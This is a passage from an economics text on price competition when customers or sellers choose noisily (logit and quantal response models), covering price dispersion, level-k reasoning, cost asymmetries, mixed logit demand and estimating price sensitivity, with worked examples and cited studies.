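Welfare in the simulation is quality minus the cost of producing the answers, so it treats noise in users' choices as error, not taste. The price of anarchy leaves those errors in place, because it compares different compute levels while users keep choosing by the logit rule. The same researchers propose an auction that removes the losses from both compute choices and user errors. It gives each task to the provider that offers the best value and pays that provider the quality it delivers minus the runner-up's value. In the market of nine models, the auction raised welfare by 25%.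 The winning provider generated 2 answers per query, compared with 16 in the original market.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Sellers may also misjudge which fee is best. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, in which the players of a game choose better actions more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, stress that players still have correct beliefs about the mistakes that others make.

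Suppose sellers follow a logit rule with precision λ, which multiplies expected profit in the way that β multiplies fees. Return to the menu of 2 and 3 with β = 1, and let q be the probability that a provider charges 3. Its expected gain from charging 3 instead of 2 is

G = 0.038q − 0.193(1 − q)

and in equilibrium the provider's own probability of charging 3 must equal the q it expects from its rival:

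q = 1/(1 + exp(−λG))

At λ = 10 the solution is q = 0.18. If the rival charges 3 in 18% of cases, charging 3 instead of 2 lowers a seller's expected profit by 0.15. At this λ, that difference gives odds of 4.6 to 1 in favour of charging 2, so the seller also charges 3 in 18% of cases.

| λ | Probability of charging 3 | Average fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 48% | 2.48 |
| 5 | 37% | 2.37 |
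| 10 | 18% | 2.18 |
| 20 | 2% | 2.02 |

As sellers become more precise, this path from random play leads to both charging 2. Both charging 3 is also an equilibrium for sellers who make no errors, but solutions near it appear only when λ exceeds about 111, because charging 3 is barely more profitable than charging 2 even if the rival is certain to charge 3. If β is below log(7/3), about 0.85, the path leads to both charging 3 instead.

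Errors can move the average fee in either direction. At β = 1 and λ = 10, they raise it to 2.18 from the equilibrium in which both sellers charge 2. At β = 0.5, where the high fee is dominant, sellers with the same precision charge 3 in 92% of cases, so errors lower the average fee from 3 to 2.92.

Market size affects fees only when sellers make errors. Having ten times as many customers multiplies the profit from each fee by ten, which has the same effect on a logit seller's choices as making λ ten times as large.

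### Errors as an explanation of price dispersion

Online shops often charge different prices for the same product even when buyers can compare them easily. Baye and Morgan (2004), in *Price Dispersion in the Lab and on the Internet*, argue that small departures from rationality by sellers are enough to explain this. Buyers in their model always take the lowest price, as in the Bertrand benchmark, so all the noise comes from the sellers.

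The sellers follow a power rule, which makes the probability of a price proportional to its expected profit raised to the power λ. This rule gives a closed-form solution. Let v be the highest price buyers will pay and F(p) the probability that a seller charges p or less. With two sellers, a price of p wins the buyer with probability 1 − F(p), so the density of prices is

f(p) = K × [(p − c)(1 − F(p))]^λ

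where K is a constant. Dividing both sides by (1 − F(p))^λ and integrating gives

F(p) = 1 − [1 − ((p − c)/(v − c))^(1+λ)]^(1/(1−λ))

For a cost of 0 and a maximum price of 100, the average posted price is 50 at λ = 0, 45 at λ = 0.5 and 25 at λ = 0.9, and it falls to cost as λ approaches 1. Calling these departures from rationality "small" understates them, however. Even at λ = 1, a seller can still easily choose a bad price, because it is only twice as likely to choose one price as another with half the expected profit.

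Baye and Morgan estimated their models on data from two independent laboratory experiments and report that the models fit remarkably well and were also consistent with prices from a leading comparison site. Bazenkov, Glamozdina and colleagues (2023) later reviewed this work in *Verification of Bounded Rationality Models of Price Dispersion* and reported that the laboratory fit was better with two sellers than with three or four. The average degree of rationality in the experiments was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is random pricing and 1 is the Bertrand outcome. For two sellers, 0.83 implies an average price about a third of the way from cost to the maximum.

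In another laboratory study, *Learning and Noisy Equilibrium Behavior in an Experimental Study*, the firm with the higher of two prices still gets a positive market share. The Nash equilibrium is the Bertrand price however large that share is. Quantal response equilibrium instead predicts that prices rise with the share, because a firm that charges too much loses less profit when the share is larger.

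Equilibrium may be the wrong description of prices while sellers are still learning. *Essays on Pricing and Learning in Bertrand Markets* (Wu, 2013) reports experiments at the University of Adelaide in which pairs of sellers set whole-number prices between a cost of 30 and a buyer's value of 100. Computers rematched participants after every period, which limited tacit cooperation. In one treatment, with 120 participants including buyers, sellers saw all the prices after each period, and the average price fell from 59.8 to 40.5 over 15 periods. In the other, sellers saw only their own profit, and the average price fell from 60.5 to 48.8.

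A static equilibrium predicts the same distribution of prices in every period, so it could match only some of the middle periods of the first treatment. A model in which sellers respond noisily to past prices fitted clearly better. Its estimated λ was about 1.5, above the limit of 1 at which the two-seller equilibrium formula stops working. When Wu simulated this model for 200 periods, the average price kept cycling. Prices fell towards cost until sellers earned so little from low prices that they tried high ones again.

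### More sellers can mean higher posted prices

The choice between the power rule and the logit rule can reverse a prediction. Wu simulated both rules with λ = 0.15, no costs and prices from 0 to 100.

| Error rule | Average posted price, 2 sellers | Average posted price, 5 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 49.2 | 33.6 |
| Logit | 37.8 | 42.5 |

Under the power rule, a seller's choices depend only on the ratios of expected profits. More rivals reduce the expected profit from high prices relative to low ones, so sellers choose high prices less often. Under the logit rule, choices depend on the differences between expected profits. With many rivals, most prices have almost no chance of winning, so their expected profits are close to zero and the seller chooses among them almost at random. Some sellers therefore post high prices they would have avoided in a duopoly. Buyers don't necessarily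 lose from this, because they pay the lowest posted price, which can fall even as the average rises.

Bayer, Dong and Wu (2019), in *The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions*, confirm that more sellers lower the average price under the power rule but can raise it under the logit rule. They also cite Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), who showed that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour if the distribution of errors is unrestricted. A good fit is therefore informative only if the researcher has fixed the form of the errors in advance.

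### A test on marketplace prices

Bazenkov and colleagues tested the power version on Yandex Market, a large Russian price-comparison site. They collected 463,502 price offers from 258 sellers for 30 household appliances in the Moscow region between July and October 2015. Buyers could sort the offers by price with one click, yet the standard deviation of a product's prices averaged about 11% of their mean.

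The researchers compared quantal response equilibrium with two other explanations. In an ε-equilibrium, sellers ignore any change that would gain them less than a small amount ε. In the loyal-customer model, sellers make no errors, but some customers buy from a particular shop without comparing prices. For each product and number of active sellers, they estimated a cost, a maximum price and a shape parameter, then compared the predictions with prices at each moment. The table gives the percentage of moments at which a statistical test did not reject each model.

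| Prediction tested | Quantal response | ε-equilibrium | Loyal customers | Uniformly random prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98% | 20% | 33% | 14% |
| Median | 92% | 12% | 43% | 15% |
| Whole distribution | 49% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.4% |

Quantal response equilibrium clearly did best. Most observed price distributions had a single peak near the lowest price, whereas the other two models predict that prices cluster at both ends of the range when there are many sellers. For 21 of the 30 products, the average price also fell as the number of sellers rose, as the power rule predicts.

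The evidence for seller error is weaker than these percentages suggest. The researchers fitted and tested the models on the same prices, and a curve with three free parameters can easily match a mean. The model failed a harder test, on the whole distribution, about half the time. Its success rate ranged from 91% for one cooktop to zero for an expensive fridge. Differences between shops could also produce a single peak, although Bazenkov and colleagues found no correlation between a shop's customer rating and its prices.

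The estimated degree of rationality, λ, was 0.56, lower than in laboratory experiments. Bazenkov and colleagues doubt that professional sellers are less rational than experimental subjects. They suggest that online conditions change too quickly for anyone to find the best price, so λ may partly measure how predictable the market is.

### Sellers who reason a fixed number of steps

Sellers can also make errors by misjudging their rivals. *Degrees of Rationality in Agent-Based Retail Markets* (Methenitis, Kaisers and La Poutré, 2019) models sellers who respond perfectly to such mistaken beliefs. A level-0 seller charges a fixed price without considering anyone else. A level-1 seller chooses the best response to that price, a level-2 seller chooses the best response to the level-1 price, and so on. Buyers follow the logit rule.

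The paper's main theorem seems to contradict the result that the markup is 2/β. If a rival's price is fixed above the seller's cost, the seller's best price is lowest at an intermediate level of buyer rationality and higher when buyers are perfectly rational.

To see why, let the seller have no costs and let the rival's margin be fixed at 1. From the closed form of the best response, the seller's fee is p = μ(1 + w), where μ = 1/β and w satisfies

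w + log w = 1/μ − 1

Differentiating this equation gives the change in w as μ rises, and hence the change in the fee:

dp/dμ = 1 + w − w/[μ(1 + w)]

This is zero when μ = w/(1 + w)². Substituting that value into the equation for w gives log w = 1 + 1/w, so w = 3.59. The lowest fee is therefore 0.78, at μ = 0.17.

When buyers are almost perfectly rational, a fee just below the rival's fee of 1 wins nearly all of them, so the seller has no reason to cut further. With a little more noise in buyers' choices, a tiny discount no longer attracts most buyers, so the seller offers a larger one. With much more noise, even a large discount wins few extra buyers, so the seller raises its fee. It matches the rival's fee at μ = 0.5 and charges more than the rival at higher values of μ.

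The contradiction disappears once the rival can respond. At μ = 0.17 the equilibrium markup is 0.34, so a rival's margin of 1 is nearly three times its equilibrium level. The table compares the equilibrium markup with the fees of sellers who reason one or two steps from a level-0 margin of 1.

| μ | Equilibrium markup, 2μ | Level-1 fee | Level-2 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
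| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

Further steps of reasoning bring the fee closer to the equilibrium fee of 2μ, which always rises with noise. The fee is lowest at an intermediate level of noise because sellers stop reasoning while their fees still depend on the arbitrary level-0 price. When buyers are very sensitive to price, each step lowers the fee only slightly, so two steps leave it far above equilibrium.

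Methenitis and colleagues also simulated markets in which the more profitable reasoning levels became more common. The simulations used ten levels, a unit cost of 0.2 and a level-0 price of 0.9. When buyers were almost perfectly rational, at a temperature of 0.002, prices repeatedly spiked and the average price was slightly above 0.9. At a temperature of about 0.2, prices were stable and the average price was lowest.

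The spikes depend on the simulation's assumption that sellers expect rivals who reason as deeply as they do to charge 1, the highest price that buyers will pay. As the highest level of reasoning spreads, sellers at that level increasingly respond to this assumed price instead of the prices their rivals actually charge. Sellers who looked at actual prices would correct the mistake.

A rival's fee can be fixed, for instance if a regulator sets it or if customers can instead produce the service themselves at a known cost. The other provider could then charge a lower fee if buyers are moderately noisy. But, as Methenitis and colleagues note, each buyer does best to choose the cheapest offer once fees are set, so no individual buyer has a reason to be noisy. A provider with a cost advantage can also lower its fee as noise increases, even when both providers respond fully to each other.

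## Providers with unequal costs or quality

When the providers are identical, more noise in customers' choices always raises fees, but when one provider has a large enough advantage, a little noise lowers its fee.

Suppose provider 1 offers a better service, supplies it more cheaply, or both. Its advantage is the difference between the two providers in quality minus unit cost:

Δ = (a_1 − c_1) − (a_2 − c_2)

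We call provider 1 the leader and provider 2 the follower, meaning only that Δ is positive. Both providers still choose their fees at the same time. Anderson and Renault (2006), in *Comparative Advertising*, point out that quality and cost advantages are formally equivalent. A service worth 1 more to customers gives its provider the same markup, share and profit as a unit cost that is 1 lower.

### One equation for the leader's share

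Let s be the leader's share in a covered market. Under the logit rule, the logarithm of the leader's odds is β times the difference in what the two providers offer:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = β[(a_1 − p1) − (a_2 − p2)]

Each fee is unit cost plus markup, so the square bracket equals Δ minus the difference between the two markups. By the first-order condition, the leader's markup is μ/(1 − s) and the follower's is μ/s. Inserting these gives

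ln(s/(1 − s)) + 1/(1 − s) − 1/s = βΔ

The left side rises with s from minus infinity to infinity, so exactly one share satisfies the equation. The left side is zero at s = 1/2, so a positive Δ gives the leader more than half the market. The leader also has the larger markup, because 1 − s is then smaller than s.

The equation is simpler in terms of the odds, o = s/(1 − s):

ln o + o − 1/o = βΔ

The leader's markup is μ(1 + o) and its profit is μo. The follower's markup is μ(1 + 1/o) and its profit is μ/o. At a given μ, an increase in Δ that doubles the leader's profit therefore halves the follower's. The equation for o needs a numerical solution because the Lambert W function, which isolates a single provider's best response, does not isolate o.

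| βΔ | Leader's share at equal markups | Leader's share in equilibrium | Leader's markup | Follower's markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.00μ | 2.00μ |
| 1 | 73% | 58% | 2.39μ | 1.72μ |
| 2 | 88% | 65% | 2.89μ | 1.53μ |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 4.90μ | 1.26μ |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 9.04μ | 1.12μ |

At βΔ = 5, nearly every customer would choose the leader if both providers took the same markup. The leader prefers to take almost four times the follower's markup and give up a fifth of the market. Anderson and Renault prove that this pattern does not depend on the logit rule. In any covered duopoly that splits evenly when the two offers are equally good, the provider with the advantage makes the better offer in equilibrium, but the gap between the offers is smaller than its full advantage.

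Fish and colleagues ran one version of their experiment with product qualities of 2 and 2.75. With β = 4 and a unit cost of 1 for both sellers, βΔ is 3, and the share equation gives a fee of 1.35 for the weaker product and 1.87 for the better one, which gets a 71% share. Including the outside option lowers each fee by about 0.01. In the experiment, the language model with the better product charged more and earned more, as predicted.

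Customers' prior beliefs can also give a provider an advantage. In the earlier example of costly attention, prior weights of 0.8 and 0.2 had the same effect as a quality advantage of 1.39μ. If those weights stay fixed, the better-known provider serves 61% of customers and charges a markup of 2.57μ, compared with 1.64μ for a rival with an identical service. Matějka and McKay (2012), in *Simple Market Equilibria with Rationally Inattentive Consumers*, likewise find that a firm sets a higher price when consumers' prior information favours it.

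### Splitting the advantage

When β is low, the providers have nearly equal shares, and we can write o as 1 + e for a small number e. Then ln o is about e and 1/o is about 1 − e, so the left side of the equation is about 3e. Hence e is about βΔ/3, and the markups approach

2μ + Δ/3 for the leader and 2μ − Δ/3 for the follower

One third of the advantage therefore raises the leader's markup, one third lowers the follower's, and the last third leaves the leader's offer better for customers. With μ = Δ = 1, this approximation gives markups of 2.33 for the leader and 1.67 for the follower, close to the exact values of 2.39 and 1.72.

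Schmutzler (2024), in *Hotelling Meets Shaked and Sutton*, derives equilibrium prices for tastes spread evenly over a range. The division into thirds is then exact as long as both firms make sales. For two shops at the ends of Hotelling's street, with a travel cost of t, the markups are t + Δ/3 and t − Δ/3.

Under the logit rule the division changes as the leader grows. Differentiating the equation for the odds shows that the leader's markup rises by

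o²/(o² + o + 1)

for each unit of extra advantage. If the follower's unit cost rises by 1, the leader raises its fee by this amount. If the leader's own cost falls by 1, its markup grows by this amount, and it passes on only the remainder to customers. When the market is almost evenly split, the leader passes on two thirds of a fall in its own cost. When its odds are 10 to 1, it passes on only a tenth, and its fee follows the follower's cost almost one for one.

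### Limit pricing

As β grows without limit, so does o, and the logarithm and 1/o become negligible compared with o. The equation then reduces to o = βΔ, so the leader's markup approaches Δ and the follower's approaches zero. If the two services are equally good and cost 0 and 1 to supply, the leader charges 1 and serves everyone. Economists call this limit pricing, because the leader charges the most it can without letting its rival undercut it at a profit.

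When customers never err, the game also has equilibria with lower fees. The follower might charge 0.60, below its own cost, and force the leader down to that level, losing nothing as long as nobody buys from it. Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, excludes such strategies because a fee at or below the follower's cost can never earn it a profit, whereas a slightly higher one sometimes can. Under mild conditions, the leader serves everyone at the follower's cost in every equilibrium that remains. One condition is that the leader would not choose an even lower fee as a monopolist, which it might do if customers can choose not to buy and the follower's cost is very high.

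The follower's own fee is harder to determine. Myatt and Ronayne (2025), in *Bertrand competition and captive customers*, give each firm a small group of customers who buy only from it, then let these groups shrink to nothing. The most efficient firm then sells at the second-lowest cost, as in the logit model. The other firms, whose offers nobody accepts, charge more than their own costs and sometimes the full monopoly price, whereas the logit follower's fee approaches its cost.

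### Why a little noise lowers the leader's fee

The table shows the equilibrium for two equally good services with unit costs of 0 and 1.

| μ | Leader's fee | Follower's fee | Follower's share | Average fee paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 2% | 0.95 |
| 0.065 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 7% | 0.92 |
| 0.08 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 9% | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | 0.93 | 1.18 | 16% | 0.97 |
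| 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 22% | 1.06 |
| 0.50 | 1.45 | 1.76 | 35% | 1.56 |

As μ rises, the leader's fee falls from 1 to about 0.90 near μ = 0.08 and returns to 1 near μ = 0.22. The average fee paid is lowest, at about 0.92, near μ = 0.065 and is back at 1 by μ = 0.17.

Like a seller whose rival's fee is fixed, the leader cuts its fee because a small discount no longer wins nearly every customer. At μ = 0.02, the follower charges 1.02. If the leader charged 1, its discount of 0.02 would attract only 74% of customers, and it would earn 0.74. At a fee of 0.94, it attracts 98% of them and earns 0.92.

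More noise also pushes the leader's fee up, because the follower charges more. The leader's fee is the follower's fee minus the discount:

p1 = 1 + μ(1 + 1/o) − μ ln o

The first two terms are the follower's fee and the last is the discount. When noise is low, the leader's odds are high and the discount grows faster than the follower's fee. As noise increases, the leader has to offer all its customers a larger discount to keep the last few, so it lets more of them go. Beyond μ = 0.08 the follower's rising fee has the stronger effect.

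At that turning point the leader has 91% of the market for every Δ, because scaling Δ and μ by the same factor scales both markups by that factor and leaves the shares unchanged. So under the logit rule, more noise lowers the leader's fee only if the leader serves more than 91% of customers.

This condition is hard to meet. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, μ is 0.25 and the unit cost is 1. Ignoring the outside option, a cost advantage would have to exceed about 1.44, which is more than the entire unit cost, before customers paid less on average than they would without noise.

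### Other kinds of error

Kaminski and Latek prove that the same pattern holds for Gaussian errors. The leader lowers its fee as noise increases if the cost gap is more than about 6.6 times the standard deviation of customers' errors. At this threshold the leader again has 91% of the market. The average fee is lowest when the standard deviation is about 12.6% of the cost gap.

Suppose two mobile phone companies have unit costs of 20 and 30 a month. If customers compared the bills perfectly, they would all pay 30. If their estimates of the difference between the bills had a standard deviation of 1.26, they would pay 28.92 on average. Kaminski and Latek use their result to explain Walmart's policy of "every day low prices". They argue that when shoppers judge prices imprecisely, a shop with low costs must charge even less for them to notice its advantage. Kaminski and Latek offer no sales data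 to test this explanation.

The size of the benefit depends on how often customers make large mistakes. The table gives the lowest average fee for four error distributions, again with costs of 0 and 1.

| Distribution of errors | Standard deviation at the lowest average fee | Lowest average fee | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.08 | 0.94 | 6% |
| Logistic (logit) | 0.12 | 0.92 | 7% |
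| Normal | 0.13 | 0.89 | 7% |
| Uniform | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0% |

The uniform case is different because errors have a maximum size, b. The leader can keep the whole market by charging 1 − b, which wins over even the customer who misjudges it most. Anderson and Renault's conditions imply that it does so as long as b is at most a third of the cost gap. Its fee therefore falls from 1 to 0.67 as b rises from 0 to 1/3. Once b exceeds 1/3, the leader earns more by charging 1/3 + b and losing some customers. With the other three distributions, a few customers make very large errors, so the leader never finds it worthwhile to win the whole market.

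### The cost of misdirected orders

Noise can lower the average fee and still leave customers and producers worse off in total. In the logit example, raising μ from 0 to 0.065 saves customers 0.084 each on average and gives the follower a profit of 0.005, but reduces the leader's profit by 0.161. Fees only transfer money between buyers and sellers, so the net loss of 0.072 is all extra production cost, which arises because 7% of orders now go to a producer whose unit cost is 1 higher. This loss grows with every increase in noise.

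Without noise, every customer would pay 1.00. At μ = 0.065, customers who choose the leader pay less (0.90), but those who choose the follower pay more (1.07).

If the advantage is in quality, the waste is that customers who mistakenly choose the follower get a service worth 1 less. The average fee does not include this loss. Adding the lost quality to the fee (measured above unit cost) gives the same totals as before, so customers still do best near μ = 0.065.

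Kaminski and Latek's claim that imperfect perception helps customers fails if the noise represents taste, because the average fee then leaves out what some people like about the follower's service. The log-sum, the right measure in this case, also favours a moderate μ. Near μ = 0.10, customers are as well off as if they all paid 0.89 for one standard service, compared with 1 when μ is zero. But this compares people with different tastes, so it does not show that the same people would gain from judging offers less accurately.

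Some customers still go to the wrong provider when the noise is taste. At μ = 0.2 the leader serves 80% of customers, but it would serve 99% if both providers charged their unit cost. Anderson and de Palma (2001), in *Product Diversity in Asymmetric Oligopoly*, conclude that high-quality goods are overpriced and underproduced. They add that a weaker product can be profitable in a fairly well covered market even if its net contribution to society is negative. Here the follower earns 0.05, but the combined surplus of customers and providers would be 0.10 higher if the leader served everyone. If the noise were error, the gain would be 0.20, because the follower's customers would get nothing extra for the higher production cost.

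The effect of better information on fees also depends on the source of the noise. Information that helps customers make fewer errors lowers μ, while information about which service suits them raises it, because they no longer treat the two as interchangeable. Anderson and Renault study the second kind. They prove that if tastes have a limited range and the leader's advantage is large enough, the leader charges a lower price and earns less profit when customers know how well both products suit them than when they know this about only one.

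A similar trade-off between fees and misdirected orders appears when customers do not know which product is better. In *Designing Vertical Differentiation with Information* (Carnehl, Sobolev and colleagues, 2026), a third party such as a consumer magazine publishes evidence on the quality of two products, and customers differ in how much they will pay for quality. Better evidence helps customers choose, but it also makes the products seem more different, so both firms raise their prices. In a covered market, customers do best if the evidence never overturns their initial ranking of the products. The mechanism differs from that in the logit duopoly, where noisy choice lowers the leader's fee because the leader must offer a larger discount.

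### Who gains from noise

Noise affects the two providers' profits in different ways. With unit costs of 0 and 1, they earn the following amounts.

| μ | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.21 |
| 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 2.11 |

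The follower always gains from more noise, which raises both its markup and its share. The leader loses customers as noise increases, and at first its markup falls too. Its profit is lowest near μ = 0.18, where it earns 22% less than it would from perfectly rational customers. Its profit returns to 1, the level with perfectly rational customers, at μ = 0.57, where it charges 1.57.

In *Differentiated duopoly with asymmetric costs*, Zanchettin (2003) finds the same asymmetry in a model with linear demand, where a parameter measures how easily customers substitute one product for the other. As the products become closer substitutes, the less efficient firm's profit falls until it leaves the market. The efficient firm's profit first falls and then rises, however small its cost advantage. Closer substitution reduces both firms' markups, but it also moves customers to the efficient firm, whose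 gain from these customers eventually outweighs the loss from its lower markup. Once the rival has left, the efficient firm can raise its price as the products become more alike, because the rival would need a larger discount to win anyone back.

In the logit example, customers and the leader have opposing interests only at some levels of noise. Up to μ = 0.065, more noise lowers both the average fee and the leader's profit. Between 0.065 and 0.18, more noise hurts both customers and the leader, since customers pay more on average and the leader earns less. The follower's profit grows by only about 0.04 over this range, and most of what customers and the leader lose goes to extra production costs. Above 0.18, more noise raises both providers' profits at customers' expense.

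## Customers who differ in price sensitivity, and estimating it from data

In most markets, some customers compare every fee and others hardly look. A mixed logit model divides customers into groups, each with its own β or view of quality, and applies the logit rule within each group. If group g makes up a fraction θ_g of customers and provider i wins a share s_ig of that group, the provider's total share is the sum of θ_g × s_ig over the groups.

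### A profit curve with two peaks

One example is a covered market with no costs in which half the customers are careful (β = 10) and half are insensitive (β = 0.5). When both providers charge the same fee, a provider that raises its fee slightly loses customers at a rate that depends only on the average β, which is 5.25. The first-order condition therefore gives a fee of 2/5.25, or 0.38, as if every customer had a β of 5.25. But if the rival charges 0.38, a provider has these options.

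| Own fee | Share of careful customers | Share of insensitive customers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 86% | 52% | 0.14 |
| 0.38 | 50% | 50% | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 10% | 47% | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.65 | 0% | 24% | 0.32 |
| 4.00 | 0% | 14% | 0.28 |

Profit peaks at a fee of 0.38, dips, and then rises to a higher peak at 2.65. At the higher fee, the provider gives up the price-sensitive customers and earns more from a quarter of the insensitive ones. When all customers have the same β, profit has only one peak.

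Equal fees of 0.38 are therefore not an equilibrium. If one provider charges 2.65, the other earns the most by charging 2.36, which wins 95% of the careful customers. The first then replies with 2.09, and fees keep falling until the tenth reply, which is 0.61. The other provider then earns more by giving up the careful customers and charging 2.70, and the undercutting starts again.

No other pair of fixed fees is stable either. A provider's best reply is to charge more than its rival only if the rival charges less than about 0.68, and that reply is between 2.56 and 2.72. But the rival would then raise its own fee to well above 2. If fees have a ceiling, the game still has an equilibrium in which providers choose their fees at random.

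The groups must differ a lot for this to happen. When they are the same size, the equilibrium holds until the careful customers are about ten times as sensitive to price as the others.

A market with two groups of customers can also have more than one equilibrium. Suppose 60% of customers are careful, with β = 4, and would rather buy nothing than pay much more than 1. The other 40% have β = 0.5 and cannot do without the service. Costs are still zero. In one equilibrium, both providers charge 0.72 and each earns 0.33. A provider that gave up the careful customers would charge 2.73 and earn only 0.29, because many of the other customers would choose its rival's lower fee. In another equilibrium, both charge 4.00, more than five times as much, and each earns 0.80. A provider that cut its fee to about 1 to attract careful customers would earn only 0.63.

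### What an average β gets wrong

In the market where some customers have β = 10 and others have β = 0.5, an analyst who fits a single β will get an estimate that depends on the fees in the data. When the fees differ by 0.10, the cheaper provider has 62% of customers, which implies a β of 5.0. When they differ by 2, it has 87%, which implies a β of 0.9. Small fee gaps mainly move the price-sensitive customers. Once those customers have all chosen the cheaper provider, a wider gap can move only the less sensitive ones.

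The average also gives the wrong equilibrium fee if careful customers have mostly stopped buying. With several groups, the first-order condition becomes

p_i − c_i = Σ θ_g s_ig / Σ θ_g β_g s_ig(1 − s_ig)

where both sums run over the groups. Each group's β has a weight of s_ig(1 − s_ig), so a group that buys almost nothing has almost no effect on the fee.

Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, use a market of this kind to study firms that gradually learn about each other's costs. In their example, 80% of customers have a β of 0.85 and value the service at 3.53, while 20% have a β of 3.5 and value it at 1.71. Buying nothing is worth 0. If both firms are known to have a unit cost of 1, the condition above gives a fee of 2.81. Averaging the two groups' parameters gives a β of 1.38 and a fee of 2.19. This is too low because the average gives far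 too much weight to the sensitive customers, who rarely buy. At the equilibrium fee of 2.81, each firm serves 39% of the insensitive group and 2% of the sensitive group.

### When an equilibrium is certain to exist

Aksoy-Pierson, Allon and Federgruen (2013), in *Price Competition Under Mixed Multinomial Logit Demand Functions*, found a condition that rules out a second peak. Each firm must win less than half of the potential customers in every group when it charges a certain high fee (c + 2/β in the logit model used here), whatever its rivals charge. Under this condition, an equilibrium exists, and the equilibria are exactly the fees that satisfy every firm's first-order condition.

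*Price Competition and the Impact of Service Attributes* (Pierson, 2012), the doctoral thesis behind the article, gives the proof. Within each group, the slope of profit has the same form as with a single β: s × [1 − β(p − c)(1 − s)]. When the fee p is at least c + 2/β, β(p − c) is at least 2, so if s is below one half, the bracket is negative and raising the fee further lowers profit in every group. Below c + 2/β, profit is concave in the firm's own fee. Together, these facts mean that profit can have only one peak.

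A stronger condition, that each firm wins less than a third of every group when it charges c + 1.5/β, guarantees a single equilibrium. Under this condition, changing a firm's own fee affects its marginal profit more than changing all its rivals' fees by the same amount, so best responses move closer together with each round.

These theorems do not cover the examples above, because they let groups differ in how they value each product but require every group to have the same β. Pierson writes that the more general case has so far proved intractable. The conditions also fail for two identical providers in a covered market, because a provider that charges less than its rival always has more than half of every group. In that case, Pierson's results need a tight ceiling on fees instead.

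The conditions are easier to meet when there are many firms and many potential customers who buy from none of them. Pierson studied drive-through burger restaurants in Cook County, Illinois, where the whole industry served at most 26% of any group of potential customers.

The thesis also contains an example without an equilibrium. Two firms have a unit cost of 1 and may charge at most 10. One group prefers firm 1 and considers its fee, but anyone in the group who rejects firm 1 buys from firm 2 at any price. A second group does the same with the firms reversed, and a third compares both fees with β = 1. Each firm therefore has some customers who ignore its fee completely. If firm 2 charges 7.08, firm 1 can earn 27.22 by charging 6.70 and competing for the third group, or 27.24 by charging 10. It charges 10, firm 2 replies with 8.79, firm 1 with 8.11 and firm 2 with 7.08, which completes the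 cycle. (These figures require group sizes of 2, 3 and 3. The thesis prints 1, 2 and 3, for which there is an equilibrium with fees near 3.8 and 3.6.)

Such cases matter for empirical work because researchers usually assume that observed prices are an equilibrium and satisfy the first-order conditions. Morrow and Skerlos warn that under mixed logit, prices can satisfy these conditions without being an equilibrium. *Price Competition Under Mixed Multinomial Logit Demand* (Lee and Çakanyildirim, 2021) gives conditions that researchers can check after estimating a model.

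### Finding the best prices for many products

Several peaks also make it hard for a large seller to find its own best prices. Zhu, He and Tawarmalani prove in *Optimal Pricing under Logit-Based Choice Model* (2026) that the problem is NP-hard even with two customer groups and two possible prices per product. No known method can therefore solve every case quickly when there are many products. They show that a fast method would also quickly solve the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums.

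A provider with one service and a short list of fees can try each fee, but 200 products with five possible prices each have 5^200 possible price lists, too many to try. A common shortcut is local search, which changes prices step by step as long as revenue rises. It can stop at a list that no small change improves, even if a very different list would earn more. Zhu and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds the best list, and in more than half of their test cases its prices earned over twice as much as those from local search. With 20 customer groups, 200 products and five price levels, it typically took about two minutes to find prices within 0.01% of the optimum.

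The seller in their model has no strategic rivals. But if rivals keep their prices fixed, the rivals' products add to customers' outside options, so finding a best response is the same kind of problem. A model in which large retailers always play best responses therefore assumes that the retailers can solve this problem.

### Reading β from market shares

To use any of these results, an analyst needs an estimate of β. Nevo (2000), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand*, explains the standard approach, which the economist Steven Berry published in 1994. With a single β, dividing a provider's share by the share of people who buy nothing removes the logit denominator. Taking logarithms gives

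ln s_i − ln s_0 = βa_i − βp_i

where a_i is quality measured relative to buying nothing. The left side comes directly from sales data, and the right side is a straight line in the fee. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, two providers that charge 1.50 each serve 46.8% of customers and 6.3% buy nothing, so the left side is 2.0. At fees of 2.00 all three shares are equal and the left side is 0. It falls by 2.0 when the fee rises by 0.50, so β is 4.

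Sales figures do not show how many people considered buying and decided not to, so the analyst has to assume a size for the potential market. Nevo, for example, assumed one serving of breakfast cereal per person per day. In a covered duopoly, the rival takes the place of the outside option, and the left side of the equation becomes the logarithm of provider 1's share divided by provider 2's.

### Why unobserved quality hides price sensitivity

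The example above works because quality stayed the same while fees changed. In real data, a provider with a better service usually charges more and still sells more. If the analyst cannot see the difference in quality, it will look as if customers don't mind the higher fee.

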